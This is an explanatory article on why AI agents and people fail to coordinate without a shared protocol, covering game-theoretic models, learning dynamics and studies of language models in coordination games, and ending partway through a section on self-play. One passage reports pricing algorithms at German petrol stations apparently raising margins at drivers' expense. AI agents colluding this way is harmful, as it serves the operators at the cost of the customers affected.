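# Coordination failures between AI agents and humans in markets and networks without a common protocol

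## What coordination requires and what a protocol supplies

Agents, whether people, machines or both, face a coordination problem when the best choice for each depends on what the others choose, and their choices can fit together in more than one way. A coordination failure is an outcome worse for the participants than another they could have reached together, and it results from how their choices fit together. David Hume's eighteenth-century example of coordination was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without agreeing on one. Today people also share roads, markets and networks with AI agents, programs that choose and act for a person or organisation (their principal). These mixed groups often lack a common protocol, an explicit set of rules that every participant knows and follows.

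Suppose two cars, one driven by software and the other by a person, reach opposite ends of a narrow bridge at about the same moment, and no sign gives either priority. If both drive on, they meet in the middle and one has to reverse, but if both wait, neither crosses. Youssef, Waterson and Plant (2025) explain in *That's a bit of a tight squeeze!* that traffic researchers class this as a deadlock interaction, in which neither driver has priority and neither can get past the other. Rows of parked cars create the same situation on ordinary streets.

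Automating both cars is not enough to make them coordinate. In *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), two automated cars approached a narrowing, each predicting that the other would hold its speed, and both stopped before it and stayed there. The deadlock went away once each car's planner accounted for how its own movements would affect the other car. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* reports a more recent case, in which a 21-second video showed two driverless taxis motionless while traffic built up behind one of them. One eventually turned right. The video does not show what each car was waiting for.

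### Two equilibria at one bridge

Game theorists would describe the bridge with a payoff table. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to car A and the second is its value to car B. A car gets 2 for crossing first, 1 for crossing second, and 0 for getting stuck.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing their own choice alone. Formally, the choices s* are an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative choice s_i, u_i(s_i*, s*_others) ≥ u_i(s_i, s*_others), where u_i is player i's payoff. "A goes, B waits" is an equilibrium because A would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting, and B from 1 to 0 by going. "A waits, B goes" is also an equilibrium, by the same arithmetic, and the payoffs give no reason to favour one over the other. This is an anti-coordination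 game, in which participants do best by choosing differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives an everyday example with the same payoffs, in which a phone line drops and each caller would rather the other rang back and paid.

The drivers need some symmetry breaking, which is a difference between them, such as a role or a random number, that lets otherwise identical agents choose differently. Politeness is not enough, since two polite drivers both wait. Choosing at random also works poorly. If each driver goes with probability p, going has an expected payoff of 2(1 − p), because it succeeds only if the other waits, and waiting has an expected payoff of p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, which gives the game a third equilibrium. Both cars then go 4 times in 9 and both wait 1 time in 9, so the drivers fail more often than they succeed. Each driver averages 2/3,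 which is less than the 1 that goes to whoever crosses second. Either driver would do better by always giving way, if the two could agree on which of them should.

### Three other games

In pure coordination the participants want exactly the same thing. Two drivers meet on an unmarked road and each keeps left or right.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
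| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two drivers meet, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and neither driver cares which comes about. Without a shared rule, even a driver who wishes the other well has to guess. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with GPT-3.5, a language model (an AI system trained to predict text, and the usual decision-maker inside recent AI agents). One copy was trained on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without the special training. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but a better model could fail the same way, because each copy had learned its own rule correctly.

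The stag hunt, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, adds risk. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A hunts hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, one equilibrium is better for both players, but they can fail to reach it. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth an expected 2q to A and hunting hare is worth a certain 1, so A hunts stag only if q is above one half. Two hunters who both want to cooperate will therefore hunt hares if they doubt each other too much, and once they do, neither gains by switching alone.

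In the battle of the sexes, participants want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. For instance, two companies need a common data format for their orders, but each prefers the one it has already built.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's format | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each matching pair of formats is an equilibrium, but if each company generously adopts the other's format, they miss both equilibria and still cannot trade. The bridge problem has the same structure. If the two drivers chose between the plans "A first" and "B first", they would need to pick the same plan and would disagree about which.

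Experiments with language models confirm that goodwill does little to produce coordination. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several older models were surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but that in coordination games "the picture reverses". For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each with the structure of a two-player game, and counted how often 15 models from 2024 and 2025 made the choices with the greatest total benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas, 70% of stag hunts and 68% of battles of the sexes. Averaged over all 15 models, the rate was 80% in pure coordination, 57% in the stag hunt and 47% in the battle of the sexes. Models differed widely in the stag hunt, with GPT-5.2 at 31% and Gemini 3 Flash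 at 85%.

### Focal points and conventions

People regularly solve problems like these, often without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Meeting there is no better than meeting anywhere else, but the station stands out, and each person expects it to stand out to the other. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

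*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the focal point as the equilibrium with the highest salience score. The paper adds that to guarantee a single focal point, one must assume that the players rank the equilibria and break ties in the same way, an assumption that matters a great deal for mixed groups.

Focal points serve for a first meeting. For situations that recur, the philosopher David Lewis offered an account in *Convention* (1969). By Lewis's definition a regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention if the following hold, and if it is common knowledge that they hold (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

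1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers general conformity, so long as at least all but one conform.
5. Some alternative regularity exists, incompatible with the first, to which everyone would prefer general conformity on the same terms.

The fourth clause makes a convention stable, and the fifth makes it arbitrary. Critics have disputed nearly every clause. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the demand for common knowledge, and Margaret Gilbert points out that some conventions survive even though few people follow them. For most purposes, a convention can be defined more loosely as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem which another regularity would have solved equally well.

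Narrow roads have conventions of this sort that an outsider could easily miss. Many drivers would say the rule is "first come, first served". One observational study that Youssef and colleagues review supports this, but other researchers dispute it. When Quante, Gimm and Schießl analysed 209 encounters at one road narrowing, they found that direction of travel, not order of arrival, mainly determined who passed first. Drivers there had developed their own rule, so a car programmed to follow the sensible rule of first come, first served would still clash with them. Elsewhere there may be no firm rule to learn. In *Narrow passage interactions*, a survey of 243 drivers, willingness to give way varied with the type of oncoming vehicle, whether the driver was in a rush and whether other cars were behind.

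### What a protocol supplies

A protocol is designed to produce the coordination that focal points and conventions produce by luck or habit. It can supply shared message meanings, an order of moves, or a rule for choosing among equilibria, but it may supply only one of these.

Drivers already share a fair number of signals, most of them movements. Pulling in to the side signals that a driver will give way, and staying near the middle signals the opposite. Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues found that drivers carry on when the other car behaves defensively and stop when it behaves offensively. Automated cars can use the same signals. In *Investigating driver responses to automated vehicles in a bottleneck scenario* (2025), Yang, Lee and Madigan studied 40 drivers in a simulator. They varied the sideways movement of an oncoming car and sometimes added an external display when they had introduced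 the car as automated. Sideways movement influenced the drivers most. The display made them more willing to go first when the car was yielding, but some found that it added uncertainty. Drivers responded alike whether or not they believed the other car was automated, which suggests that an automated car can use human signals at a bottleneck without first earning a reputation.

Clear messages may not be enough for coordination. Two drivers can each signal "after you", understand each other, and still both wait. An order of moves solves this. If one agent acts first and the other sees it, the second makes the best reply. This works in all four games: the second car waits, the second driver keeps to the same side, the second hunter joins the stag hunt, and the second company adopts the format already in use. But at the bridge and in the choice of format, the first mover gets 2 and the second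 gets 1, so the participants may compete over who moves first.

A rule can settle which equilibrium the drivers choose. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (2024) assumes that where an obstacle blocks only one lane, traffic law generally gives the free lane right of way. This rule works because both drivers can see which lane is blocked, but it need not be fair. In dense traffic, the paper's ideal is an equal flow from both sides, which strict priority for one lane would not produce. A coin toss that both drivers can see is fairer. If heads means A goes first and tails means B does, each driver's average payoff is 3/2, compared with 2/3 when they randomise separately, and neither gains by ignoring the coin. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and a traffic light is an everyday example.

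### Coordination failure, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. When agents' objectives differ but overlap, conflict is any outcome short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Collusion is successful cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want.

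Their definition of "conflict" is broader than the everyday one. Each driver at the bridge would rather go first, so on a strict reading a standoff there counts as conflict, as does a failed battle of the sexes. But these failures are more like driving on opposite sides of the road than like an arms race. A better test is whether each participant would play its part in a good outcome if it were sure the other would. At the bridge and in the stag hunt, each would, and the problem would be solved. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would take advantage of the other. The participants' aims are incompatible, and no agreement about signals or turns will help unless something also changes the incentives.

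In collusion, the harm comes from coordination that succeeds. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite. The stations may have coordinated well, at drivers' expense. Anything that makes coordination easier, including a common signal, could also make collusion easier.

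The same authors expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, while conflict and collusion may get worse. The prediction about miscoordination seems plausible for agents with a common goal and time to talk. It is less obviously right for groups that mix people and automated participants, because the two differ in more than ability.

### How automated participants differ from people

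One difference is speed. Hammond and colleagues make an exception for split-second decisions, which leave no time to exchange messages, and a person needs more time for such an exchange than a program does. Another difference is number. Developers can copy a trained system at little cost and run millions of instances, so behaviour that would be a nuisance in one person can overwhelm a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest.

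Copies of a model are also much more alike than people are, which helps when agents need to make the same choice but hurts when they need to make different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models play single rounds against copies of themselves, without communication, and told each model that its counterpart was the same model. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is a baseline equilibrium, +1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. Several of the smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored above zero in pure coordination games and below −0.5 in anti-coordination games. The two frontier models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the baseline in nearly every game, so identical agents are not bound to fail when they need to choose differently.

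The last difference is that an AI agent did not grow up in any particular place. It has read about Grand Central Terminal, but it may not find the same things salient as the person it has to meet. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and measured how often two members of a group picked the same answer. When the task was to coordinate, models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, with the widest gaps where the obvious answer depended on culture. Longer reasoning did not help. One model produced increasingly elaborate arguments and then picked the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or exceeded the human score. However, that score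 measures agreement within a group, so models that agree with one another could still disagree with the person they need to coordinate with.

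## How adaptive agents settle on an equilibrium, and when they do not

When a game has several equilibria and no protocol picks one, participants usually reach an equilibrium by repeatedly observing what others do and adjusting their own choices. The outcome of this equilibrium selection depends on both the payoffs in each equilibrium and how much participants lose by misjudging one another. Some ways of adapting never settle on an equilibrium.

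### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In the stag hunt described earlier, a hunter would go for the stag if the partner was more likely than not to do the same. Suppose instead that a hare is worth 3, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, and hunting stag alone still brings nothing.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

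The equilibrium in which both players hunt stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that both do better there than at the other one. But if the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag yields 4q on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is the better choice only if q is above 3/4. A hunter who doesn't know what the partner will do and treats the two choices as equally likely expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare is risk-dominant.

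John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced both terms. In a game with two players and two choices, multiply what each player would lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Each hunter would lose 1 by deviating from the stag equilibrium, for a product of 1, and 3 by deviating from the hare equilibrium, for a product of 9, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten argued that rational players would nevertheless choose the stag. Harsanyi abandoned this view in 1995 and adopted risk dominance as the criterion.

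The same arithmetic shows how much random behavior a cooperative group can tolerate. Suppose a share u of a hunter's possible partners choose at random, perhaps because they are newcomers following their own rule, and the rest always hunt stag. The chance of meeting a stag hunter is then (1 − u) + u/2, or 1 − u/2. This stays above 3/4, the threshold for stag hunting to be the better choice, as long as fewer than half the partners choose at random. If the share u always hunt hare instead, the chance falls twice as much, to 1 − u, and stag hunting stops being the better choice once u reaches one quarter. Hunters will also switch to hares if they wrongly think that most newcomers act at random, and others who see them switch will have good reason to do the same.

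Risk dominance does not select either equilibrium at the narrow bridge. By deviating alone, A would lose 2 and B would lose 1 from "A goes, B waits", while A would lose 1 and B would lose 2 from "A waits, B goes". The product of the two losses is therefore 2 in both cases. The two companies choosing a data format face the same tie.

### Adaptive play with occasional mistakes

Lewis required common knowledge for a convention. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that a population can arrive at one without any, and with only modest rationality. Young's model, known as adaptive play, repeats the following steps:

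1. Chance draws the players for one round from a large population.
2. Each player looks at a sample of what earlier players did.
3. Each player chooses the best reply to that sample, as if the others will act the way the sample suggests.
4. Now and then a player makes a mistake, or experiments, and does something else.
5. The round's choices join the record from which later players sample.

Without the mistakes in step 4, play in coordination games settles for good, with probability one, on an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Any such equilibrium can become the convention, because once the whole record shows people hunting hare, every sample does too. Mistakes make every convention temporary, because enough of them close together will change the samples and make the population switch. *The Evolution of Conventions* therefore examines what share of its time a population spends at each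 convention. As mistakes become rarer, this share goes to zero for some conventions. The others are stochastically stable, and in games with two players and two choices they are essentially the risk-dominant equilibria. In larger games the two can differ.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached much the same result with a different model, in which a finite population shifts towards whichever strategy is currently doing better while random mutations keep changing some players' strategies. In symmetric games with two strategies and two strict equilibria (where a player who deviates alone always does worse), a large population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. This is also the payoff-dominant equilibrium if both strategies have the same worst payoff. The stag hunt does not meet that condition, because the worst payoff is 0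 for stag and 3 for hare.

A small example shows why hare wins. Each of 20 hunters makes the best reply to the share that hunted stag in the previous round, but has a 5% chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If the group is hunting stag, six mistakes in one round lower the share of stag hunters to 14 in 20, which is below 3/4, so everyone's best reply in the next round is hare. This happens about once in 3,000 rounds. To return to stag, at least 16 hunters must make a mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 160 million billion rounds. The group will therefore spend almost all of its time hunting hares, although every member would prefer that they all hunt stag.

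The process can also be slow. In the same example with 40 hunters instead of 20, the first switch takes about 340,000 rounds on average. A population that starts with a good convention may therefore keep it for longer than anyone would observe it, even if theory predicts that the convention will eventually be replaced. Switches can happen much sooner if players interact mainly with a few neighbours, because a change can then begin in a small group.

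These predictions depend on how players adapt and how they err. If players copy whoever is doing best instead of working out a best reply, the payoff-dominant equilibrium can win in the long run. Critics have also questioned whether mistakes become equally rare everywhere, since people are likely to be more careless when a mistake does them little harm. The calculation above also assumes that hunters make mistakes independently, which is doubtful in mixed groups. If 16 of the hunters were copies of one model, a single flaw could make all of them err in the same round, and a switch that would otherwise take longer than the age of the universe could happen in an afternoon, in either direction.

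### When adaptation does not settle

Young's players see different samples, so they do not all react in the same way at the same time. Without some such difference, adaptation can fail even at the bridge. Suppose the two cars meet there every day, and each makes the best reply to the other's past record. Going is better if the other car has gone less than 2/3 of the time. Suppose also that a car waits if the other has gone exactly 2/3 of the time, and that both go on the first day.

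On the first day both cars go and get stuck. Each has now seen the other go every time, so on the second day both wait. Each has then seen the other go half the time, so on the third day both go. Before long they are repeating the pattern "go, go, wait" in step, and they never pass each other. Each car correctly learns that the other goes 2/3 of the time, which is also the probability of going in the game's randomised equilibrium. But in that equilibrium the drivers randomise separately, so they sometimes get across.

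One might hope that a cleverer rule would always work. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that within a broad class of rules none does. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on what everyone is doing and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. In symbols, the rate of change of player i's strategy is F_i(x; u_i), where x lists everyone's current strategies and u_i is player i's own payoff function. Almost any realistic rule is uncoupled, because it is far easier to see what others do than to know what they want. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

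- Players adjust continuously, smoothly and without randomness.
- Their adjustments depend only on the current state, with no memory of how they got there.
- The rule has to work for a whole family of games, each with exactly one equilibrium, and the family includes every game sufficiently close to a particular example.
- Working means that play reaches the equilibrium from any starting point, and that small disturbances near it die away.

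Under these assumptions, no uncoupled rule leads players to equilibrium in every game in the family. The theorem holds however rational the players are, so making them smarter does not help. Each game has only one equilibrium, so the failure does not come from having to choose among several.

One of the two proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three players each have two options. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each option half the time. If one of player 3's two ways of differing becomes slightly more valuable, player 3 will keep randomising only if player 1's choice probabilities change to make both options equally good again. The equilibrium probability that player 1 chooses a given option therefore moves from 0.5 to, say, 0.51, although player 1's own payoffs have not changed.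 A rule that always converges must leave player 1 at 0.51 when the other two are at 0.5 in this new game. Because player 1's rule takes no account of player 3's payoffs, it must do the same in the original game. The rule therefore does not move player 1 back to 0.5, and the same argument applies to the other two players.

Stability depends on a matrix that describes how each player's movement responds to each player's position. The diagonal entries, which describe how each player responds to their own position, are all zero, so the matrix's eigenvalues add up to zero. These eigenvalues determine whether disturbances grow or shrink. For every disturbance to die away, all the eigenvalues would need negative real parts, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

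Uncoupled rules still reach equilibrium in some families of games, including two-player games of pure opposition and two-player potential games, in which a single function tracks how each player's payoff changes. In these families, a player's own payoffs reveal much about the other's. The theorem therefore matters most where participants do not know what the others want, which is common when a person deals with an unfamiliar agent acting for an unfamiliar principal. Dean Foster and Peyton Young also found uncoupled rules that stay close to equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it.

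### What randomness and memory restore

If players can choose at random, they can search for an equilibrium by trial and error. But no player can tell alone when the group has found one, because each can check only their own payoff. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) worked out how much players need to remember. They assumed that everyone sees everyone's past actions, and that the players' rules are uncoupled (no player's rule depends on the other players' payoffs) and do not change over time.

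Two players can settle on an equilibrium by remembering only the last round, if there is an equilibrium in which neither randomises and each player always has a single best reply. Each player repeats their last action if it was the best reply to the other's, and otherwise chooses at random. At the bridge, two stuck cars each toss a coin and get past each other with probability one half, so they need two tries on average. Once they succeed, they keep their roles.

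With three or more players, remembering one round may not be enough to reach an equilibrium. A player who is already making the best reply has to stay put, because the group might already be at the equilibrium as far as that player can tell. In one of the paper's examples, all three players would have to move to a third option, which pays them 6 each, to reach equilibrium, but from some starting points only one of them is ever free to move.

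A second round of memory solves the problem for every game that has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. If every player made the same choice in the last round as in the round before, and a player's own choice was the best reply to the others, that player repeats it. Otherwise, the player chooses at random. Players use the repetition as a cue to check their choices, and any player who finds a better reply breaks the pattern by randomising.

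Fulfilling this guarantee can take a very long time. Suppose ten players have two options each and only one of the 1,024 combinations is an equilibrium. The players have to hit it by chance twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds. Software might play that many, but people would not. Hart and Mas-Colell accept that this is exhaustive search and hardly what anyone means by adapting. They also show that convergence in Jordan's game is ruled out by even a mild requirement for sensible behaviour, namely that players never choose the option that currently looks worst.

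Equilibria that involve randomising need more memory. If players remember a fixed number of recent rounds, the long-run frequencies of their choices can come as close as desired to an equilibrium, but their behaviour from round to round may not. If they can instead keep a finite set of notes about any past rounds, their round-to-round behaviour can converge as well. In both cases, the amount of memory needed depends on how close to equilibrium the players want to get and how large the payoffs can be.

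### Learning by forming beliefs

A player could form beliefs about the other's strategy, update them each round, and choose the best plan given those beliefs, rather than follow a fixed rule. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who do this in an infinitely repeated game will eventually predict each other accurately and play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. Players need to know only their own payoffs, but their initial beliefs must give a positive probability to any course of events that has a positive probability under the strategies actually in use. The equilibrium they reach is one of the repeated game, and it may be a poor one, such as both players hunting hares forever in a stag hunt.

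The condition on beliefs is demanding, because each player's strategy depends on that player's own beliefs about the other. Foster and Young showed in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that it can be impossible to meet. If players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, there are games in which perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent can see the action and may change course, which makes the prediction wrong. This result is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because players in Foster and Young's games cannot have the kind of beliefs that theorem assumes.

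People learn what to expect of others from long experience with people, and AI agents may not behave the same way. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 language models played 38 kinds of game. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22.2% of the time after its opponent had betrayed it, a pattern that matches no standard strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much more as a person might expect, cooperating 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after betrayal. Someone who expects others to return favours would learn to predict Claude quickly, but might explain away LLaMA's behaviour for a long time.

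### What no-regret learning guarantees

A less ambitious approach does come with a general guarantee. Instead of predicting the others, a player looks back and asks whether some simple substitution would have paid. For any two actions a and b, the player's regret is the average gain the player would have made by choosing b every time they chose a:

R(a→b) = (1/T) × the sum of [u_i(b, others) − u_i(a, others)] over the rounds in which player i chose a,

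where T is the number of rounds so far. A no-regret rule ensures that, in the long run, none of these averages stays above zero. One simple way to do this is to switch away from the last action with a probability that rises with the regret for having chosen it.

No-regret cars could not stay stuck in step at the bridge, because this pattern leaves each car with high regret. A car goes in 2/3 of the rounds and would have earned 1 in each of them by waiting, so its regret for going is 2/3. It waits in the other 1/3 and would have earned 2 in each of them by going, so its regret for waiting is also 2/3.

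If every player uses such a rule, the record of their joint choices approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium, such as the traffic light example, is a probability distribution over joint choices such that, if a device drew a combination and told each player only their own part, nobody could gain by doing something else. Formally, for every player i and every pair of actions a and b, the sum over the others' choices of p(a, others) × [u_i(a, others) − u_i(b, others)] is at least zero. This is the no-regret condition with the probabilities p in place of the frequencies. The players need no traffic light because they all react to the same history, which links their choices. Hart and Mas-Colell describe a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must come from either the equilibrium concept or the adjustment process.

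No correlated equilibrium at the bridge leaves the cars stuck more than 5 times in 9, which is the failure rate when they randomise separately. The guarantee therefore limits how often a pair of no-regret cars fails in the long run, but they could still fail more often than not. It applies only to long-run averages, and it does not determine which correlated equilibrium the players approach, or even ensure that they settle on a single one. It also requires every player to follow a no-regret rule. Such a rule protects an AI agent's own average payoff whatever others do, but if the person at the other end of the bridge does not learn in the same way, their joint record need not approach a correlated equilibrium.

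### People and AI agents adapting to each other

Most methods for training AI agents to work with people treat the person as having habits that the agent must discover and match, but people adapt too. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem this can cause. It treats each equilibrium of a shared task as a convention, and two conventions are incompatible if one partner's half of the first does not fit the other partner's half of the second. If the agent and the person each respond to what the other did last time, the interaction "may oscillate or drift" and never reach an equilibrium. Suppose they are cooking together, and the agent starts on one recipe and the person on another. Each then switches to the other's recipe, so they still do not match.

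The remedy Biswas and colleagues propose is to have the agent reason about how the partner will adapt. They treat the partner as part of the agent's uncertain environment, with two hidden features: the convention the partner currently follows, and the way the partner changes in response to the agent. Exact calculation would be far too slow, so they approximate it by training in stages:

- Level-0 agents follow fixed strategies and do not model their partner.
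- Level-1 agents train with level-0 partners and learn to adapt to them. They stand in for people.
- The level-2 agent trains with several level-1 partners, so it learns to deal with partners who are adapting to it.

Agents at each level do not learn while the next level trains. This keeps partners from developing private signals together, which makes jointly trained agents perform much worse with partners they did not train with.

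Biswas and colleagues tested this in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks have to make one of three salads without talking, and each salad needs an ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen. Agents trained by existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with partners who did not adapt. With adaptive partners they had not met before, six agent designs succeeded only 35% to 63% of the time. After staged training, the same six designs reached 68% to 92%, and the paper's own design went from 63% to 82%. The training mattered more than the design, since every design improved and the paper's own did not do best. But the adaptive partners in this test had the same kind of training as the partners the level-2 agents had practised with, which must have helped.

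The successful pairs coordinated by taking on different roles, a form of symmetry breaking that the drivers at the bridge lacked. Level-1 agents learned to wait, and when paired with a fixed partner they committed to a recipe second in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent trained with partners who wait, and it learned to go first. It committed before its partner in 79.6% of episodes, and the partner adopted its recipe in 84% of those. Agents trained by the older methods committed first in only 23% to 46% of episodes, and many of their episodes ended in deadlock.

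The task became harder when partners could make only some of the salads. The level-2 agent learned to pick up a single ingredient and hold it to see how the partner reacted. Overall it succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 28% to 41% for the older methods. But when the ingredient did not suit the partner, the agent switched in only 61% of cases, and even then it succeeded just 21% of the time.

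A small test with 25 people gave similar results. Each played two rounds of five episodes with the new agent and two with PACE, the strongest of the older methods. The pairs delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE. Performance improved over a round with the new agent and stayed flat with PACE, and participants rated the new agent as more adaptive.

Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games. Staged training avoids this problem by assuming that one side reasons a step further than the other. Two agents that had both learned to lead would presumably clash, just as two that had both learned to wait would stand still. The leading agent also chooses the recipe, which does no harm when all salads are worth the same but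 would matter in a battle of the sexes game, where the two players prefer different outcomes.

### Language models and taking turns

In a repeated battle of the sexes, people often take turns getting their way. This is fair, and it is stable because the players are at one of the two equilibria in every round. They use the round number to choose between the equilibria, as they could use a coin toss.

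*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would take turns. Players earned 10 points when both chose the option they preferred, 7 when both chose the option the other player preferred, and 0 when their choices differed. GPT-4 played ten rounds with a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two matched in half the rounds. It earned 50 points but would have earned 85 by taking turns. Rewording the game, relabelling the options and changing the payoffs made no difference.

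GPT-4 detected the pattern but did not act on it. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move while playing, its predictions were right from the fifth round on. When it observed the same game without playing, they were right from the third. When the researchers then told it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it took turns from the fifth round on.

This remedy also worked with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play against either the ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. Participants who played the version that predicted first coordinated more often, scored higher in the battle of the sexes, and were more likely to think they had played against a human. Their scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not change, which fits the distinction between failing to coordinate and having opposed interests.

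Several later models have done better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested four of them in repeated battles of the sexes. In the first round, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose opposite options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already fairly well coordinated. All four improved with repetition, and by the end Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to perfect and GPT-4o was moderately coordinated, but Llama 3.1 405B was still mostly failing.

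Affonso's tests include more recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 25 models had coordination rates between 62% and 85%, averaged over six games that include two versions each of the battle of the sexes and the stag hunt. The average is hard to interpret because one of the six games is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. The nine frontier models also played only scripted opponents, once in each condition. Newer models therefore probably coordinate reasonably well with simple partners, but we can infer little from these results about how two frontier models, or a frontier model and a person, would adapt to each other.

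Letting models communicate does not always help them coordinate. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that communication consistently improved coordination in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but tended to reduce it in the battle of the sexes. The second result is less certain because the researchers ran fewer trials of that game to save on computing costs.

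An AI agent's behavior can also change suddenly after people have adapted to it. In Affonso's cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while that of Google's rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash). Coordination rates varied much less between models. Still, a company that has spent months learning how one version behaves may have to start again after an upgrade, and its supplier's agent may be upgraded in the same week.

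## When agents trained apart meet each other and people

When a supplier upgrades its agent, the company it supplies has time to learn the new version's habits. But two drivers at a junction, whether human or AI, meet once, for a few seconds, and have to rely on habits they formed elsewhere. Those habits can clash even if both drive very well.

Researchers study two versions of this problem. In zero-shot coordination, teams may agree on a training method but train their agents separately, and the agents must succeed at their first meeting. In ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues formalised in 2010, an agent joins teammates of any kind and may learn about them as it goes. Meeting a pedestrian is ad hoc teamwork because the pedestrian has not agreed to anyone's training method, but many of the methods researchers test with people come from zero-shot coordination.

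### How self-play produces private conventions

In self-play, a learning program controls all the players and rewards them for their joint score. At first they act at random. When a combination of choices happens to score, training makes each player more likely to repeat its part, even if another combination would have done just as well. These chance successes become conventions, and a second run with different random numbers produces different conventions.

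Self-play also produced programs that beat people at Go without playing against any in training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain that an agent gains when an opponent makes a worse move than it expected, but when a partner does so in a shared task, both lose. In their example, an agent that expects its partner to make the best choice aims for a reward of 8, and gets 1 when the partner does something else.

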